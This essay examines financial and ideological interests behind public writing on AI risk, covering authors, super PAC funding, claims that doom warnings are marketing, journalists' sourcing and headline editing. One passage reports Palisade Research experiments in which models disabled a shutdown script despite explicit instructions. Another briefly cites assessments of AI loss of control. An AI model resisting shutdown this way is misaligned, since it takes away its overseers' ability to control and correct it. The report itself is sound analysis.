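Readers often distrust a book or article about AI risk before finding a mistake in it. They may object to the author's employer, the source of funding, the lack of checking before publication, or a journalist's choice of people to quote. Much of this distrust has a basis in fact, because most people who write about AI risk for general readers have something to gain or lose. But people on every side have such interests. The most common accusation, that warnings of extinction are a sales pitch, fits the evidence poorly.

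### What the authors stand to gain or lose

Eliezer Yudkowsky campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* reports that in 2023 he called in *Time* for air strikes on data centres in countries that break limits on computing power. He has a reason to resist good counterarguments, because if he came to think that superintelligence was safe, he would have to disown two decades of work, and his institute, MIRI, would lose its purpose. But he has changed his mind about superintelligence before, since he founded MIRI to build one.

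Barnett and colleagues, who wrote *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, have the opposite interest. Their company, Mechanize, builds simulated workplaces in which AI companies train their agents, and its stated aim is to automate all work. The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose would probably put Mechanize out of business. Yet the essay's best argument is that training shapes an AI system far more directly than evolution shaped people, and the strength of that argument doesn't depend on who makes it.

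Other writers, such as Paris Marx, host of the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, have made a career of criticising the industry. The standfirst of *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (Marx, 2026) describes stories of rogue agents as a way to get press and impress investors, and calls the environmental threat greater. A host whose listeners expect to hear that technology companies exaggerate has little to gain from agreeing with those companies about the danger. The news site Zeteo ran the essay a day after one by Soares.

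Critics have looked hardest for hidden interests in the case of Jacob Coxon. Pirate Wires, a publication about Silicon Valley, obtained an email in which a communications firm that also represents Yudkowsky tried to book Coxon for an interview on September 9, the day after he resigned. That same day a Fox News presenter asked him whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", and he replied, "Not at all." The conservative site RedState disputes his answer in *AI 'Whistleblower' Said He Had No Outside Help. Then the Receipts Dropped* (2026). If the email and Pirate Wires' two unnamed sources are accurate, his answer was at least misleading. The reporting doesn't contradict his statement to the Washington Post that he hadn't worked with any organisation to promote his announcement before he posted it.

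Townhall's *The Story Behind the Resignation of an Anthropic AI Researcher* (2026) adds that in 2022 Coxon received a $20,000 scholarship from Good Ventures, a foundation of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who funds campaigns for strict AI regulation. The scholarship was worth much less than the Anthropic shares Coxon gave up. According to RedState, he still holds OpenAI shares, and a slowdown could reduce their value. Townhall concedes that none of this necessarily disproves what he said, and Asianet Newsable's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Who Warned AI Could 'Kill Us All'* notes that the Pirate Wires investigation doesn't challenge his claims about AI.

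### Who pays

Political money is the easiest to trace because American campaign groups must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Leading the Future, which wants lighter regulation of AI, is a super PAC, a group that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. It reported receiving $25 million between January and March 2026 (Leading the Future, 2026). Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) traced all of that money to the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and its founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. By the end of March, Andreessen, Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Brockman's wife Anna had given $75 million of the group's $75.5 million, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

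AI companies also fund the other side. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reported in late September that Leading the Future had $125 million and that Public First Action, which wants more government oversight, had raised $80 million. Half of that $80 million came from Anthropic. (Public First Action is not the London polling firm Public First.) Meta planned to spend another $65 million on groups active in state politics, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts the total from AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million.

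The two main networks spent $50.7 million on the 2026 primaries, 42% of it on one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York and lost in June. These figures come from an analysis by The Intercept, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). The Intercept also found that Leading the Future had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware companies, which a watchdog alleges breaks disclosure rules.

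Most of the campaign money pays for advertisements, many of which don't mention AI, but some of it affects what people read about the subject. Build American AI, Leading the Future's non-profit sister organisation, paid for a campaign that offered influencers money, for example $5,000 per TikTok video, to present Chinese AI as a threat. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* recounts that the journalist Taylor Lorenz received an offer and wrote about it for WIRED. Lorenz and Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI safety watchdog, later connected Build American AI to two X accounts called "Doomers are dumb" and "John Doomer". If they are right, an anonymous post that makes one side look foolish or violent may come from its opponents. Obsolete's author also has an interest, as he has a forthcoming book and opens the article by advertising an event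 for it.

The money behind AI-safety research is harder to trace, because American charities don't have to publish their donors' names and outsiders depend on what the donors disclose. A few donors supply much of the money. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, distributes Moskovitz's money and helped pay for both AI Impacts' survey and the Forecasting Research Institute's study of sceptics and concerned experts. Townhall reports that Moskovitz has also invested in Anthropic. Teams that look independent may therefore share a funder. But the sceptics in the institute's study barely changed their estimates, which is not the result a donor would want if they were seeking alarming findings.

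### Whether warnings of doom are marketing

Critics often accuse AI companies of warning about extinction to make their products look powerful. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, distinguishes this from the accusations that companies want to distract from present harms and that they want rules that shut out smaller competitors.

Serazio (2026), in *AI might "kill us all." That's still a savvy sales pitch*, makes a moderate case for the first accusation. Serazio, who teaches communication at Boston College, argues that customers will trust a technology that could end civilisation with routine tasks such as answering emails. OpenAI and Anthropic are also preparing to sell shares to the public and need investors to believe that their products are powerful. He accepts that the risks can be real, but thinks the warnings help to sell AI whether or not anyone intends them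 to. His argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that the warnings are insincere or false. A column in The Indian Express, *The AI apocalypse is a marketing trick*, goes further and calls the talk of immense wealth or existential threats "a cynical misdirection".

AI companies' advertising gives little support to the theory that they use fear to sell their products. Serazio studied more than seventy AI commercials and found themes such as efficiency and entrepreneurial empowerment. The commercials advertised help with tasks such as organising a book club or writing a child's fan letter. If companies believed that fear sold their products, they would presumably use it in their commercials.

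Anthropic planned to tell investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Companies disclose risks partly to protect themselves if investors sue, so the warning is weak evidence of either salesmanship or sincerity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noticed in *AI #192* that Anthropic's message to investors differed from what it says elsewhere, so any one of the company's statements may not be its full view.

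Warnings can also hurt a company's business, which good marketing would avoid. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* points out that politicians responded to Coxon and Hubinger with calls for hearings and pauses, which could reduce revenue and hurt both companies' share sales. It concludes that if the warnings were a marketing attempt, they were "a massive failure". Hubinger also admitted that Anthropic had no plan for aligning a superintelligence, which would be a strange thing to say to promote its products.

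Alexander's best evidence is about timing. Dario Amodei discussed the danger of superintelligence in a debate with Yudkowsky and others in October 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed, so he can't have invented his fear to promote a company he hadn't yet founded. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, Amodei hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of laboratories to prevent an arms race. The adviser later told the New Yorker that Brockman kept asking how OpenAI could raise more money and win.

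Many people who warn about AI have no company to promote. Most of the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey were academics, and 72% of those surveyed wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. Some former employees of AI companies risked money to speak. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing $2 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. But several people with a large financial stake in AI are not issuing warnings. Yann LeCun runs a $3 billion AI company and says he isn't worried, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia oppose a broad slowdown.

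Alexander overstates his case when he calls all three accusations "clearly false". His evidence makes it very unlikely that companies invented the fear, but a company can still use a fear its founders sincerely hold. He also claims that independent experts are "just as concerned" as company staff, which nobody can know without a representative survey of the staff. Alexander also has a stake in the dispute, since he co-wrote *AI 2027* with Kokotajlo, whom he cites as an example.

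The accusation about regulation is harder to settle. Anthropic's $40 million for candidates who favour oversight could reflect a sincere fear of AI, a wish to burden competitors, or both. A common industry plan is hard to reconcile with the fact that OpenAI's president is funding the opposite policy. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments suggest that distraction doesn't work on individual readers, although companies could still try it.

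Big Technology also notes that people who leave AI companies can profit from speaking out, through podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at campaign groups. Their reasons for leaving vary. Down To Earth's *‘We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans’* lists several recent departures, including Alex Turner's from Google DeepMind over "killer drones". Counting all such resignations would therefore overstate how many people left because they feared extinction.

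### Whom the public gets to hear

Palisade Research's video interviews, which appeared in September 2026, were meant to let laboratory staff speak for themselves. Palisade recorded 22 interviews and had published 12 when SMARTmania reported on the series. Palisade says the sample isn't representative, partly because people with something to say were the most likely to agree to an interview. The only interviewee from Anthropic was a former employee, Jeffrey Ladish, who founded Palisade.

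If the three companies had 10,000 employees between them, Palisade could have found 22 worried employees even if only one in 400 was worried. The videos are still good evidence that some well-informed people inside the companies are afraid.

In the interviews, some of these people do explain how they think about their own position, and their remarks would not help an employer sell its products. Neel Nanda said he would leave Google DeepMind if he didn't believe his work reduced the risks. His colleague Mary Phuong, when asked about marketing, encouraged viewers to be suspicious of her because the laboratory pays her. Juan Felipe Ceron Uribe, who works on alignment at OpenAI, described the companies as racing each other "kind of blindfolded". Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and DeepMind, thinks companies exaggerate how much they need an agreement with rivals before they can slow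 down.

Palisade Research wants to persuade people, and its experiments are easier to check than its interviews. Its *Help keep AI under human control* describes models that disabled a shutdown script despite explicit instructions not to. Volkov (2025) explains in *High Integrity Research Practices at Palisade* that the group independently records every exchange with a model and stores all the data because its claims are controversial. Other researchers can look for mistakes in such records, but viewers couldn't judge the ten interviews that Palisade hadn't released.

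Journalists also choose whose views to take seriously. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* complains that reporters hardly asked how Coxon and Hubinger had reached their conclusions and assumed that the people who make the technology must know best. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who objects to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". It says journalists listen to people in the industry with awe and either ignore critics or put them in a "sceptics box".

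IBTimes Australia's article about five leading experts fits this description. All five think that AI could wipe out humanity, and critics get part of one paragraph near the end. A reader could easily conclude that experts agree, but AI Impacts' survey shows that they don't. However, CNN interviewed Heidy Khlaaf and Eric Xing at length, and Fortune and The Indian Express ran columns by sceptics. Bender's remark is an observation, and somebody would have to count whom the press quotes to show that it favours one side as a whole.

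### Editing, headlines and encyclopedias

Peer review might not have caught the error in the water figure in Karen Hao's *Empire of AI*, and research papers contain similar errors. Hou and colleagues, for example, misread one of their own results. The bigger difference between peer review and trade editing is that reviewers can make a scientist answer known objections or weaken a conclusion before publication. A trade editor may ask for the same changes, but a publisher that has paid for a bold book has little reason to insist on them.

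Titles and headlines leave out even more, because they have to be short and attract readers. At a newspaper, an editor usually writes the headline after the reporter has finished. The title *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* omits a condition stated in the book, that the builders use anything like today's methods. Cybernews' *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* presents the payments as fact, but the article says that, according to the Midas Project, more than 80 influencers have "likely" received money. The summary above the Los Angeles Times' article on Hubinger attributed his personal estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic". The full headline of Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) claims that "Everyone Hates AI", but the line below it mentions only a "bipartisan backlash".

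Quick editing also lets simpler mistakes through. IBTimes Australia described LeCun as "Meta's" when he was running his own company, which misled readers about where his interests lay.

Wikipedia's rules let editors cite an opinion piece for what its author thinks, but seldom for facts. Editors generally avoid self-published work such as blogs, unless the writer is an established expert whose work on the subject has already appeared with independent publishers. Even then, they don't use it for claims about other living people. Books from respected publishers rank higher. These rules are sensible for volunteers who can't investigate every claim, but they rank sources by how they were published rather than by whether their claims are true. Under them, Hao's book would rank above Andy Masley's self-published criticism of it, even though Masley was right about the water.

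### What an interest proves

Yudkowsky has a stake in the claim that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, and Barnett and his colleagues have a stake in denying it. If having a stake in a claim were enough to refute it, both this claim and its denial would be false, which is impossible. A stake is therefore a reason to check what someone says, but it doesn't show that they are wrong.

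Partisanship matters most when a reader has to take someone's word. Suppose a campaigner would warn of a danger 95% of the time if it was real and 90% of the time if it wasn't. The warning is only 1.06 times as likely if the danger is real, so it is almost no evidence of it. Now suppose an employee with valuable shares would speak out 20% of the time if the danger was real and 5% of the time if it wasn't. Her warning is four times as likely if the danger is real, so it is much better evidence.

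The second calculation assumes that the employee can tell whether the danger is real. Hinton has called estimates of that danger gut feelings, and sincerity does not make them reliable. Resignations are therefore better evidence of what a person saw inside a company, such as haste or neglected safeguards, than of whether humanity will survive.

Readers can examine an argument or a set of data for themselves, so neither depends on trust in this way. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI #189*, complains that opponents of AI safety mainly attack the people associated with it, especially effective altruists. He has taken a side too, but his complaint is fair when critics offer nothing but such attacks. It also applies to anyone who dismisses Barnett and his colleagues because of what their company sells.

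In Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that existential risks are "necessarily somewhat speculative", because concrete evidence may come too late. But they note that governments can't prepare for every imaginable disaster, and don't worry much about alien invasions, for example. They believe a probability has no authority by itself, and that officials who use one to restrict people's freedom must be able to explain it to the people affected. By this standard, a speculative book that sets out its reasoning is more useful than a bare figure such as "10%", because readers can find the step they doubt.

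Forecasters can also have a reason to sound confident. The economist Tim Harford gives the example of Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who heavily advertised his successes even though his method didn't work especially well. In *The problem with P(doom)*, Harford (2026) sees more promise in forecasts of smaller disasters, because people would survive to check them, while nobody can score a forecast of extinction.

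Harford describes a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast harms that range from the loss of a thousand lives to the loss of a tenth of humanity. The systems put the chance that AI causes the loss of a tenth of humanity at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. They put the chance of such a catastrophe from any cause at 8.5% by 2050. These forecasts are as speculative as anyone's, but people can start to score the ones about smaller losses within a few years.

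### How the International AI Safety Report differs

The *International AI Safety Report* also has to discuss events that have never happened, but unlike most popular works, it grades its evidence and sets out where experts disagree. The January 2025 edition described the range of expert opinion on loss of control instead of choosing one expert's number. Some experts considered loss of control implausible, some thought it likely, and others gave it a modest likelihood but thought it deserved attention because it would be so severe. Readers can therefore see how wide the disagreement is without first deciding whom to trust.

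Describing expert views as ranging from "implausible" to "likely" gives little guidance to someone who has to make a decision, and it doesn't show how many experts hold each view or how good their reasons are. Popular authors commit to a conclusion and defend it, so their arguments are often easier to test.

Yoshua Bengio has said, in his own name, that the present course is like "playing Russian roulette with humanity". The 2026 International AI Safety Report, which he chairs, judges that current systems lack the capabilities to escape human control. The two statements are compatible, since the first is about where AI development is heading and the second is about current systems. But someone who had read only the first would probably think the danger was much closer than someone who had read both.
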